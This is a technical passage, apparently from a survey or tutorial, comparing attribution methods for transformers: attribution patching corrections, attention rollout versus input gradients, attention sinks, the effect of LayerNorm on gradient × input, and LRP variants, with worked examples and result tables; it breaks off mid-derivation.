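The correction recovered many of the missed components and accounted for most of the improvement on the city prompts. The full method, AtP\*, also handles cases where a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. It does this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, but only the softmax correction for attention components over many pairs, because the cancellations tend to differ from prompt to prompt.

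They tested only a few sets of prompts and a single model family. They also compared rankings, not the sizes of the estimated effects, so their results support using the correction to find important keys and queries but don't show how accurate its estimates are.

### Later corrections

GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, changes the gradient itself. On the backward pass, it divides the scores by a temperature above 1 before computing the softmax derivative, which spreads the attention more evenly. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives the temperature as 2. In the two-token example, this raises the derivative from 0.0025 to 0.023, and the estimate for lowering the score by 12 becomes −0.27, which is better than −0.03 but still far from −0.995. However, this test changes only one score, so it isn't entirely fair to a method meant for joint changes.

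GIM also corrects double counting in self-attention, where a token's embedding affects both its query and its key. For example, if an embedding X = 3 gives a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, their product is 180. Setting X to zero removes 180, but a linear estimate from the gradient gives a drop of 360, because the gradient counts the full product once through the query and once through the key. GIM therefore halves this gradient. The same doubling affects gradient × input. Without biases, the key terms of all tokens together contribute Σ_t α_t s_t (c_t − f) to the total, and the query term contributes the same amount.

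Fixing the softmax may not be enough. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from a non-linear step at the patched component. The paper adds an estimate of the curvature and tests it on models of up to 9 billion parameters. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Pythia results. Keys and queries feed directly into the softmax, so a local correction should help them more than most other components.

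The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 experiment, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Then patching the worst few components exactly may be more useful than improving the gradient for all of them.

How much of an intervention's effect passes through the attention weights depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* replaced a model's whole internal state at a position with the state from another input, and freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect. It also trained an intervention to change the output by replacing only part of the state. In that case, the part of the effect that did not follow the intended route went largely through the attention weights at the position where the model makes its prediction. A trained intervention can change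 scores enough to undo saturation, which replacing the whole state may not do. Freezing attention may therefore approximate the effects of ordinary replacements well but those of trained interventions poorly.

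## Encoders of several layers: attention combined across layers compared with gradients

The formulas so far describe a single attention layer, but the base version of BERT, a text encoder Google released in 2018, has 12. From the second layer on, an attention weight refers to a position whose vector already mixes information from many tokens. To compare attention with input gradients, researchers therefore have to combine the weights of all layers into one score per input token. Writing out the gradient of a two-layer model shows what such a combination leaves out.

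### The gradient as a sum over paths

Take an encoder with two layers, one head per layer and skip connections, but no feed-forward or normalisation layers. Let α_it be the attention weight from token i to token t in the first layer, and β_ij the weight from token i to token j in the second. The matrices V_1 and V_2 turn a token's vector into what each head adds to the output, per unit of attention. After the first layer, token i has the vector

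h_i = e_i + Σ_t α_it V_1 e_t.

The model reads its prediction from the classification token, which we number 0:

f = w·(h_0 + Σ_j β_0j V_2 h_j).

With frozen attention, the gradient with respect to e_t is

∇f = 1[t = 0] w + α_0t V_1^T w + β_0t V_2^T w + (Σ_j β_0j α_jt) V_1^T V_2^T w.

Each term corresponds to one kind of path from token t to the output. The first uses only skip connections, so it appears only when t is the classification token. The next two use attention in one layer and the skip connection in the other. In the last, a token j attends to t in the first layer, and the classification token attends to j in the second. Each path contributes the product of its attention weights and the product of its value matrices.

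If attention isn't frozen, each attention step can also be a key or query step, which adds more paths. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) writes the full Jacobian of a model with any number of layers as a sum over these paths.

The number of different matrix products grows quickly with depth. In each layer, a path goes through either one of the heads or the skip connection. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 13^12, or about 23 trillion, paths, even without the feed-forward layers.

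### What attention rollout keeps

Attention rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights over heads, mix each layer's attention matrix half and half with the identity matrix to represent the skip connection, and multiply the results. In the two-layer model, token t's score is

R_0t = ¼ (1[t = 0] + α_0t + β_0t + Σ_j β_0j α_jt).

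These are the same four kinds of path, with the same attention products, but with each value matrix replaced by the identity.

Comparing the two formulas gives conditions under which rollout is proportional to the gradient norm:

- Attention is frozen, so there are no key or query terms.
- Each value matrix leaves w unchanged, so that V_1^T w = V_2^T w = w. The gradient is then 4R_0t w.
- If a layer has several heads, their matrices all act on w in the same way, so that averaging the weights loses nothing.
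- Any feed-forward and normalisation layers rescale all paths by the same factor.

We can relax the second condition slightly. If both matrices multiply w by some positive number λ, rollout still works, provided the skip connection gets a share of 1/(1 + λ) instead of one half.

Training does not push a model towards these conditions. In BERT-base, a token's vector has 768 entries but each head's value vector has only 64, so no head's matrix can be the identity. Heads would also be redundant if they all acted on w the same way.

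Rollout is easier to defend as an upper limit on the gradient. If no value matrix lengthens a vector, the gradient norm with frozen attention is at most 4R_0t |w|, because the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) derives a bound of this type for deeper models, treating the attention weights as independent of the values and the normalisation layers as a constant factor. Under these assumptions, a token with a tiny rollout score must have a small gradient, but a token with a large score may have a gradient of any size from zero up to the limit.

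### Two paths that cancel

Suppose each embedding in the two-layer model has two entries. The first holds the word's sentiment, which is −2 for "slow", 2 for "moving" and 0 for the classification token. The second starts at zero, and the model reads its prediction from this entry of the classification token. The first layer's head adds the sentiment of the attended words to the second entry, and the second layer's head subtracts it.

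The classification token gives "slow", "moving" and itself the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the first layer, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in the second. In the first layer, each word attends only to itself. We again hold attention fixed:

| | slow | moving |
|---|---|---|
| Attention product, first layer then skip | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Attention product, skip then second layer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attention product, both layers | 0.70 | 0.22 |
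| Rollout (sum divided by 4) | 0.425 | 0.155 |
| Gradient norm | 0 | 0.2 |

The first two paths from "slow" have the same attention product, but one adds the word's sentiment to the prediction and the other subtracts it, so the gradient for "slow" is exactly zero, although its rollout score is well above that of "moving". The paths through both layers contribute nothing to either word's gradient, because the first head writes only to the second entry and the second head reads only the first entry. Yet these paths make up 41% of the rollout score for "slow" and 35% of the score for "moving".

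If the second head added sentiment instead of subtracting it, attention and rollout would stay the same, but the gradient norms would be 1.0 and 0.4, and rollout would rank the words correctly. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object to rollout in general because it does not distinguish positive from negative contributions, so a token can score highly when its contributions should have cancelled out. They also note that rollout gives the same scores for every class.

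### Agreement within a head and across BERT

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) compared attention with gradients in each of BERT-base's 144 heads. They ran the pretrained model, without further training, on 1,800 examples from MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used the norm of the Jacobian to measure how strongly a head's output depends on each of its own inputs. Pearson's r between this norm and the attention weights was above 0.85 for 90% of heads. Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks, was above 0.95 for three quarters of heads.

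One would expect this from the single-head formula. Pascual and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the gradient being only a first-order approximation, but the algebra suggests another reason. If attention were frozen, the Jacobian of a head's output with respect to one of its inputs would be the attention weight times a fixed matrix, and the correlation would be exactly 1. The gap must therefore come from the key and query terms.

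They then took the gradient of each head's output with respect to the original input tokens instead. Pearson's r fell below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median head's r was below 0.25 in each of the last four layers. So attention can show very well how a head's output depends on the head's own inputs and still be a poor guide to how it depends on the original tokens.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) had already measured the mixing that causes this. They computed the norm of each hidden vector's gradient with respect to every input token, then divided each norm by the sum over all tokens. On sentence pairs from MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, the token at the same position as the hidden vector had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the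 largest share for 30% of positions.

A share of 10.7% is still far more than the roughly 2% each token would get from an equal split in texts of this length. A token can also remain identifiable when its share is small. A trained linear map, followed by a search for the closest input embedding in the sentence, recovered the original token from 93% of the last layer's vectors.

### Agreement between rollout and input gradients

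Abnar and Zuidema tested whether combining attention across layers helps. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural, and it reached an accuracy of 0.96. They also used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which others had trained on SST-2 to classify sentences by sentiment.

Besides rollout, they tried attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of an edge in a graph and computes the maximum flow from the output to each input token. A path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 adds 0.2 to a rollout score, but it can carry a flow of 0.4, the smaller of the two weights. Paths that share an edge also share its capacity.

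The table gives the mean Spearman correlation between each score in the last layer and two other measures of importance. Blank-out replaces a token with an unknown-word token and measures the effect on the probability of the correct class.

| Task and comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, input gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Verb number, blank-out | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
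| SST-2 (DistilBERT), input gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, combining layers raised the correlation with blank-out much more than the correlation with gradients. Raw attention from the first layer alone had correlations of 0.53 and 0.69, about as high as rollout's, but the correlations for the third and fourth layers were near zero. On SST-2, none of the scores correlated much with the gradient. Those figures come from only 100 sentences, and the correlation had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across sentences, so the small advantage of rollout and flow is weak evidence.

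In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) multiply scores across layers as rollout does, but replace the attention weight with the length of the vector that one token contributes to another. This score includes the value vector and, in some versions, the token's own vector from the skip connection. The full method, GlobEnc, also includes both of the layer's normalisation steps but leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward part.

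They compared these scores with a gradient saliency in BERT-base, which they had trained separately on SST-2, MNLI and HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech. The figures are mean Spearman correlations:

| What each layer's score contains | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, equal share for the skip connection (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured share for the skip connection | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
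| Weighted values, no skip connection | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Weighted values and skip connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The second row shows that the fixed share of one half is a problem, because BERT's layers mostly preserve a token's own vector and mix in less from other tokens than standard rollout assumes. Including the first normalisation step without the second lowered the correlation on SST-2 to −0.21. Modarressi and colleagues suspect that very large weights in the two steps partly cancel each other.

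Results were similar in BERT-large and ELECTRA. In BERT-large, correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.21 for standard rollout and from 0.76 to 0.83 for GlobEnc. In ELECTRA, they ranged from −0.37 to 0.01 for rollout and from 0.47 to 0.68 for GlobEnc. Multiplying across layers also raised the correlation, as value-based scores from BERT-base's last layer alone reached only 0.41 on SST-2.

This doesn't show that value-based scores follow every kind of gradient better than attention does. Modarressi and colleagues' saliency multiplies the gradient by the embedding entry by entry and takes the norm of the result. An embedding with a larger norm tends to increase both this saliency and the value-based score, which may account for part of the agreement. In a single head with frozen attention, the plain gradient norm is exactly proportional to the attention weight, so multiplying the weight by the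 norm of the value vector could only make the match worse.

Value-based scores don't solve the problem of opposite signs either, because they multiply and add lengths, which are never negative. In the two-layer example, they would also give "slow" a positive score. Their high correlations suggest that such complete cancellation is uncommon in the models tested, or at least rarely determines the ranking.

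These correlations come from small encoders of 2018 to 2020, but rollout is still used. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) includes rollout and last-layer attention among its explanation methods for BERT. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, object that rollout ignores the size of the values and the feed-forward layers. Like rollout, their method multiplies contributions along paths, but only within a layer, and it computes the contributions with Integrated Gradients. For each head, they multiply an input token's share of the attention output by the head's share of the layer's output, and they sum the products over heads.

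Suzuki and colleagues check their products against a direct calculation for the whole layer, which is a more specific test than a correlation with input gradients. In BERT-base, how well the two matched depended mainly on the neutral input from which they started the attention calculation, and little on the one for the feed-forward part. Replacing attention weights with gradients therefore requires choosing a neutral input, which rollout doesn't need.

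### Attention sinks

Some tokens receive a lot of attention but contribute very little. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) compared attention weights in BERT-base with the lengths of the transformed value vectors, which are the value vectors multiplied by the head's output matrix. Across 992 Wikipedia passages, the Spearman correlation between the two was −0.69 for the separator token (which marks the end of each part of the input), −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for other tokens.

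The large weights on separators are therefore multiplied by short vectors, so the product is small. This supports an earlier proposal that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length, but attention hardly depended on frequency.

Researchers now call such heavily attended tokens attention sinks. A gradient norm doesn't discount them, because the value term, α_t W_v^T w, does not contain the value v_t. Suppose that in a single head a separator has 0.8 of the attention and c_t = 0, while a word has 0.2 and c_t = 3, so that f = 0.6. If r_v and r_k are perpendicular and have length 1, the scores are:

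| | Separator | Word |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gradient norm, frozen attention | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gradient norm | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| α_t c_t | 0 | 0.6 |

The separator ranks first by both attention and gradient norm, yet the whole prediction comes from the word. Both measures are calculated correctly, since if someone changed the separator's embedding, its new value would enter the output with a weight of 0.8. But the separator is the same in every text, so the large gradient measures the effect of a change that users would never make.

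Multiplying the gradient by the embedding usually helps, but it doesn't always remove the sink. With frozen attention and no bias, gradient × input is α_t c_t, which is zero for the separator. If the value is small only because a bias cancels the transformed embedding, gradient × input can remain large because it leaves out the bias.

When a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries, many different sets of attention weights give the same output. Brunner and colleagues subtract the component of the weights that the values cancel out, which has no effect on the head's output, and call the rest effective attention. This removes the peak of attention on separators in BERT's middle layers.

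But the gradient still depends on the original weights. With frozen attention, for example, the original and alternative weights that both gave f = 0.6 for "slow but moving" give different gradients. The gradient norm therefore depends on the parts of attention that effective attention discards.

Many language models have an attention sink at the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that this is useful because it limits how much tokens mix as they pass through many layers. The path formula shows this effect in a two-layer model. If every later token puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token in both layers, the paths between ordinary tokens that use attention in both layers carry at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the weight. A small change to one word then has little effect on the others.

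In the same model, rollout from a later token gives the first token a score of 0.70, since masking lets the first token attend only to itself. Most of the explanation would then rest on a token that may add almost nothing. Abnar and Zuidema warned that masking biases rollout and flow towards early tokens even without a sink, because more positions can see them. They recommend correcting for this before applying either method to a masked model.

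### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, proposed a method that discounts sinks by using the derivative with respect to the attention weights. In an encoder, as Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, write the formula, the method replaces each layer's attention matrix A with

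I + mean over heads of (A ⊙ max(∂f/∂A, 0)),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. It then multiplies these matrices across layers, as rollout does. The 2020 method from Chefer and colleagues had a similar form, but multiplied the derivative by a relevance score instead of the attention weight.

In a model with a single head, ∂f/∂α_t is c_t, so each word's score is α_t max(c_t, 0). In "slow but moving", the scores are 0, 0 and 1.2. These are the gradient × input scores with frozen attention and no bias, except that negative scores become zero. The separator in the last example also scores zero. However, "slow" and "but" get the same score, although "slow" counts against the prediction and "but" has no effect on it. Finding the evidence for a negative review requires running the method again with −f, which gives "slow" a score of 0.6.

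With more layers or heads, removing negative values can also change the ranking. In the two-layer example, "slow" contributes −1.0 through the first layer and 1.0 through the second, while "moving" contributes 0.6 and −0.2. The method keeps only the positive parts, so "slow" scores 1.0 and "moving" 0.6. If it kept the signs, the scores would be 0 and 0.4, each word's exact contribution to the prediction.

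Keeping the signs doesn't make the method exact in general, because the method uses the derivative of the final prediction in every layer. The score of a path with attention steps in both layers therefore contains two such derivatives. Doubling w doubles the prediction and the scores of paths with one attention step, but it quadruples the scores of paths with two. The ranking of tokens can therefore depend on the scale of the model's output, unlike a ranking by input gradient. This doesn't matter in the example, because the paths with two attention steps score zero.

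Cui and colleagues tried keeping the signs in vision transformers. In their examples, this separated the target from other objects better than the original method when an image showed several kinds of object, but worked poorly when it showed only one. When they took absolute values instead, the explanations did not distinguish between classes. Dropping the negative values is therefore a practical compromise, and it may explain why products of attention and its gradient did comparatively well in Liu and colleagues' sign test. That test used only the top-scoring token, so it would not show that the method gives harmful and irrelevant words the same score.

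## Normalisation layers and the sum of gradient × input scores

In the single-head example with tokens A, B and C, the gradient × input scores added up to 0.397, although the prediction was only 0.198, so the scores can't be read as shares of the prediction. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced this kind of mismatch to the attention head and LayerNorm. LayerNorm, which we left out of the two-layer model, subtracts the mean of a vector and divides by its standard deviation. To correct the mismatch, they hold the attention weights and LayerNorm's denominator constant when computing the gradient. In their experiments, most of the improvement came from holding LayerNorm's denominator constant.

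### The extra amount in an attention head

With a fixed query and no biases, token t's gradient × input score is α_t c_t + α_t s_t (c_t − f). Over all tokens, the first parts add up to f, and the second parts add up to a covariance:

Σ_t α_t s_t (c_t − f) = Σ_t α_t (s_t − s̄)(c_t − f) = Cov(s, c).

Here s̄ = Σ_t α_t s_t is the average score under the attention weights. Subtracting it changes nothing, because the products α_t (c_t − f) add up to zero. The total is therefore

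Σ_t e_t·∇f = f + Cov(s, c).

In the example, the covariance is 0.199, and 0.198 + 0.199 = 0.397. Token C adds 0.312 to the covariance because its score and its contribution are both far below average, while B subtracts 0.113.

The query term contributes as much as the key terms, so if we also count the embedding that supplies the query, the total becomes f + 2 Cov(s, c), or 0.596.

Scaling the embeddings gives both results more quickly. If we multiply every embedding by a number λ, the sum of the gradient × input scores is the rate at which the prediction changes with λ at λ = 1. The values grow in proportion to λ, which by itself would change the prediction at the rate f. The attention scores also grow, so attention becomes more concentrated on tokens that already had high scores, which changes the prediction at the rate Cov(s, c). If the query also scales, the attention scores grow in proportion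 to λ², and this second rate doubles.

The covariance can be negative and larger in magnitude than the prediction. Suppose one token has a score of 2 and a c_t of 0, and another has a score of 0 and a c_t of 1. The prediction is 0.12, but the gradient × input scores add up to −0.09 even before we count the query. Scaling up all the embeddings would lower the prediction, because attention would shift further towards the token that contributes nothing.

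The total at least does not depend on the zero point of the scores. Subtracting 2 from every score in the example changes the individual gradient × input scores but not their sum, which is still 0.397.

In Proposition 3.1, Ali and colleagues state the result with the query included, for a head with many queries. They assume that the inputs and the scores both average zero under every query's attention weights. The general equation in their appendix suggests that this assumption isn't needed. It contains the average of s_t times the centred input and the average of the centred score times the input, and both are already covariances because centring one of the two factors is enough.

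Taken literally, the assumption would also be very restrictive. Ali and colleagues leave the value matrix to a later layer, so a head's output in their notation is the weighted average of its inputs. If that average were zero for every query, the head would always output zero. They say they centre the variables mainly to get a simple equation, and the equation holds without centring.

### Why LayerNorm nearly cancels the sum

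In its usual form, LayerNorm works on the entries x_i of one token's vector:

y_i = (x_i − x̄)/√(Var(x) + ε),

where x̄ is the mean of the entries, Var(x) is their variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Most models then apply learned weights and biases, which we can treat as a separate linear layer.

If ε were zero, doubling x would double both the numerator and the denominator, and the output would stay the same. The prediction would not change either, so the gradient × input scores of the entries would have to add up to zero, whatever the rest of the model does. With ε included, multiplying x by λ changes y_i at the rate y_i ε/(Var(x) + ε) when λ is 1, and therefore

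Σ_i x_i ∂f/∂x_i = ε/(Var(x) + ε) · Σ_i y_i ∂f/∂y_i.

This is Proposition 3.2 in slightly different notation. With a variance of 1 and ε at a common setting of 0.00001, the scores at the layer's input sum to only about a hundred-thousandth of the total at its output.

For example, LayerNorm turns the vector (6, 3, 0) into (1.22, 0, −1.22) if ε is negligible. Let the prediction be the first entry of the output:

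| | First entry | Second entry | Third entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 3 | 0 | |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | −0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, denominator held constant | 1.63 | −0.41 | 0 | 1.22 |

Holding the denominator constant makes LayerNorm linear, and the scores add up to the prediction again.

Ali and colleagues define the layer using the mean and variance of one entry over all the tokens of a text, whereas most transformers use the mean and variance over the entries of one token. Their proof covers both versions because it applies to any set of numbers that share a mean and a variance. In their version, the scores of different tokens cancel each other within each entry. In the usual version, the cancellation is between the scores of a single token's entries, so a token whose vector reaches the rest of the model only through a LayerNorm gets a gradient × input score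 of almost zero, however important it is.

The gradient norm doesn't have this problem, because a gradient that is perpendicular to the token's vector can still have a large norm even though its dot product with that vector is zero. Newer models such as Llama 3 use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, and the scaling argument applies to it unchanged.

### How the denominator changes the ranking

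A LayerNorm above a skip connection or an attention head receives a sum of contributions from several tokens. The cancellation then affects how the tokens compare. The following calculation is our own and assumes frozen attention, no biases and a negligible ε.

Let a_t be token t's score when the denominator is constant, so that the a_t add up to f. Let p_t be the token's share of the variance, which is the covariance between its contribution and the whole vector, divided by the variance of the whole vector. These shares add up to 1. Differentiating through the denominator as well gives each token the score

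a_t − p_t f.

With invented numbers and f = 1, three tokens might have these scores:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with constant denominator, a_t | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of the variance, p_t | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Score with the full gradient | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |

Token 3 adds nothing in the direction that the model reads, but it makes up most of the vector. Enlarging its contribution would increase the normalisation denominator and shrink the other tokens' contributions, so the full gradient gives it the largest absolute score. This score correctly describes the effect of a small change, but it is a poor measure of which tokens produced the prediction.

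Freezing the attention weights alone can't restore the sum of the gradient × input scores. In BERT, each LayerNorm follows a skip connection. If the attention weights are constant and there are no biases, the input to the first LayerNorm scales in exact proportion to the embeddings. The token scores must then add up to almost zero, with positive and negative scores cancelling out.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

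Ali and colleagues present their remedy as a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) explains that LRP was first designed in 2015 to score the pixels of an image. That paper adapted LRP to transformers to measure the importance of attention heads, but did not propagate the relevance scores all the way back to the input tokens.

LRP starts with the model's output, called the relevance, and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed into it. In a linear layer without biases, each input's share is proportional to what it added to the unit's value. If a unit has the value 2 because its inputs added 3 and −1, and it receives a relevance of 4, it passes back 6 and −2. These sum to 4, so relevance is conserved at every step as well as across the whole model.

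Gradient × input fits into the same scheme. If a layer turns x into y, and R(y_j) is the gradient × input score of y_j, the chain rule gives

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i)(x_i/y_j) R(y_j).

For a linear layer without biases, gradient × input is exactly the LRP rule. Ali and colleagues could therefore check each part of the transformer separately for conservation and replace only the rules that fail to conserve relevance. In an attention head, they treat the attention weights as the fixed weights of a linear layer, so the query receives no relevance. In LayerNorm, they treat the denominator as a constant.

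A programmer only has to mark these two quantities as constants and then compute ordinary gradient × input, which for a single head gives α_t c_t. This also saves some computation. On SST-2, an explanation took 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 0.017 seconds for gradient × input on the unchanged model.

Ali and colleagues tested conservation on two trained models, one for SST-2 and one that classifies handwritten digits represented as graphs of image patches. With their rules, the scores added up to nearly the model's output, and the researchers attribute the gap to biases. With plain gradient × input, the totals for the digits were almost anticorrelated with the output. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that freezing attention in vision transformers retained 82% of the relevance, so conservation is only approximate in practice.

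Conservation is also a weak requirement, because giving every token an equal share of f would satisfy it and explain nothing. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and a rule that splits relevance equally between two factors. Computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24, but the most relevant number is 4 in the first and 2 in the second.

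In practice, this puts scores on a common scale, which makes them easier to compare between texts. Ali and colleagues used these scores to look for bias in a DistilBERT model trained on SST-2, by collecting those of people's names across many reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names that pushed the model most towards a positive classification included "lee" and "barry", and those that pushed it most towards a negative one included "chan" and "castro".

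### Adding words back in order of importance

To compare explanation methods, Ali and colleagues replaced every token of a text with an unknown-word token. They put the original tokens back one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and recorded the probability of the correct class after each step. A good ranking raises this probability early, which gives a larger area under the probability curve. In a second test, they removed tokens in order of increasing absolute score and measured the squared change in the output, which should stay small.

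| Method | Insertion, SST-2 (higher is better) | Insertion, IMDb (higher is better) | Removal, SST-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 0.708 | 2.56 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 2.43 |
| Attention × its gradient, all layers | 0.821 | 0.872 | 2.26 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 |
| Frozen attention | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 |
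| Frozen LayerNorm | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 |

Ali and colleagues tested the effects of freezing LayerNorm and freezing attention on nine datasets, including tweets, dialogues and molecules. Freezing LayerNorm improved the insertion score on all nine, by 0.005 to 0.083. Freezing attention alone improved it on six, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on two. On SST-2, freezing LayerNorm raised the score by 0.060, while freezing attention raised it by 0.008. On IMDb, freezing attention alone made the ranking slightly worse.

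The key and query terms therefore don't seem to be the main reason gradient × input ranked tokens poorly in these models. Once LayerNorm was frozen, removing these terms as well helped on all nine datasets, but by at most 0.015. The gain was clearer in the removal test on SST-2, where the error fell from 1.78 to 1.56.

Removing the two terms did little harm to these models' rankings and usually improved them slightly, but the terms may still be large or contain useful information. The insertion score depends only on the order of the tokens, and a term can change the total a lot without changing the order much. Gradient × input also multiplies a token's key term by its embedding, which brings in the score s_t and its arbitrary zero point. If the terms contain useful information about where attention would move, this multiplication could hide it.

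### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 scores come from small models, and the methods that Ali and colleagues beat are no longer the strongest. The main newer rival is AttnLRP (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024). It passes half of the relevance back through the attention weights instead of treating them as constants, a choice that researchers still dispute. It still treats the denominator in normalisation layers as a constant.

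Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared the two methods on a task with a known answer. A language model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and a good explanation should point to the verb's subject. They also noted that early implementations of the 2022 rules did not apply LRP inside the feed-forward blocks, and they used a complete version. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

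| Model | Random | Gradient × input | Gradient norm | Ali and colleagues' rules | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 8 | 29 | 78 | 69 | 78 |
| BERT-large | 8 | 21 | 56 | 56 | 64 |
| GPT-2 small | 28 | 26 | 59 | 74 | 71 |
| GPT-2 XL | 28 | 32 | 58 | 82 | 78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24 | 37 | 28 | 69 | 88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 38 | 28 | 75 | 89 |

(For the gradient norm, Arras and colleagues tried the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm and reported the better one.)

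Plain gradient × input was close to random in GPT-2, and Ali and colleagues' rules were far better in every model. In BERT there was a large gap between the gradient norm and gradient × input, as one would expect if LayerNorm mostly damages the dot product with the input. But the norm barely beat chance in Llama, so this can't be the whole explanation. AttnLRP beat the older rules in BERT and Llama but not in GPT-2, where a third method, ALTI-Logit, did best. ALTI-Logit also holds the attention weights and the denominator constant. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families.

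All three LRP-like methods hold the denominator constant, which fits the 2022 finding that normalisation matters most. But Arras and colleagues did not freeze the two parts separately, so their results don't directly confirm that finding.

You et al. compared how well the methods predict the effect of leaving out one token. In BERT-base on SST, Pearson's r between the scores and the true effects was 0.52 for Ali et al.'s rules and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDb, it was 0.26 and 0.25, so neither method predicts the effects well on long reviews. Attention rollout had a correlation below 0.1 on both datasets. When they instead removed tokens in order of importance, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and Ali et al.'s rules on IMDb.

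In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used more realistic cases, collecting errors that small Qwen3 and similar open models made on benchmarks for mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. For 60 of these errors, they masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong output token. On average, they had to mask 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with Ali and colleagues' rules and 3.7 with a plain gradient.

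In one case, the model used a comma although the user had forbidden commas. Both LRP methods gave high scores to words such as "not allowed" and "commas", whereas the gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", which described the requested text. Tan and colleagues consider the two LRP methods comparable for this purpose, which seems right because the difference and the sample are both small.

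LRP rules do less well at finding important components inside a language model. In *Matryoshka attribution*, gradient × input averaged 0.15 on a benchmark for this task, and RelP, a method based on LRP, averaged 0.26. Integrated Gradients with ten steps reached 0.47, but it requires computing the gradient at several points instead of one.

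## Vision transformers: whether to discard the gradient that passes through the softmax

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. ViT-B/16, a common version, divides a 224 × 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Attention then works as it does for text, so anyone using gradients to explain the model must again decide whether to hold the attention weights constant, as Ali and colleagues did in 2022. Several methods from 2026 also hold them constant, but AttnLRP, from 2024, passes relevance back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

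### Splitting a layer's gradient in two

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from the observation that each layer of a vision transformer has the form

F(x) = L(x) x + b,

where the matrix L(x) depends on the input and the bias b is constant. In an attention layer, L(x) contains the attention weights and the value matrix. In LayerNorm, it contains the denominator. GELU, the activation function in the feed-forward blocks, multiplies each number by a gate between 0 and 1, so L(x) contains the gates.

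If the input changes by a small δ, the product rule gives the change in the output as

L(x) δ + (the change in L(x) caused by δ) x.

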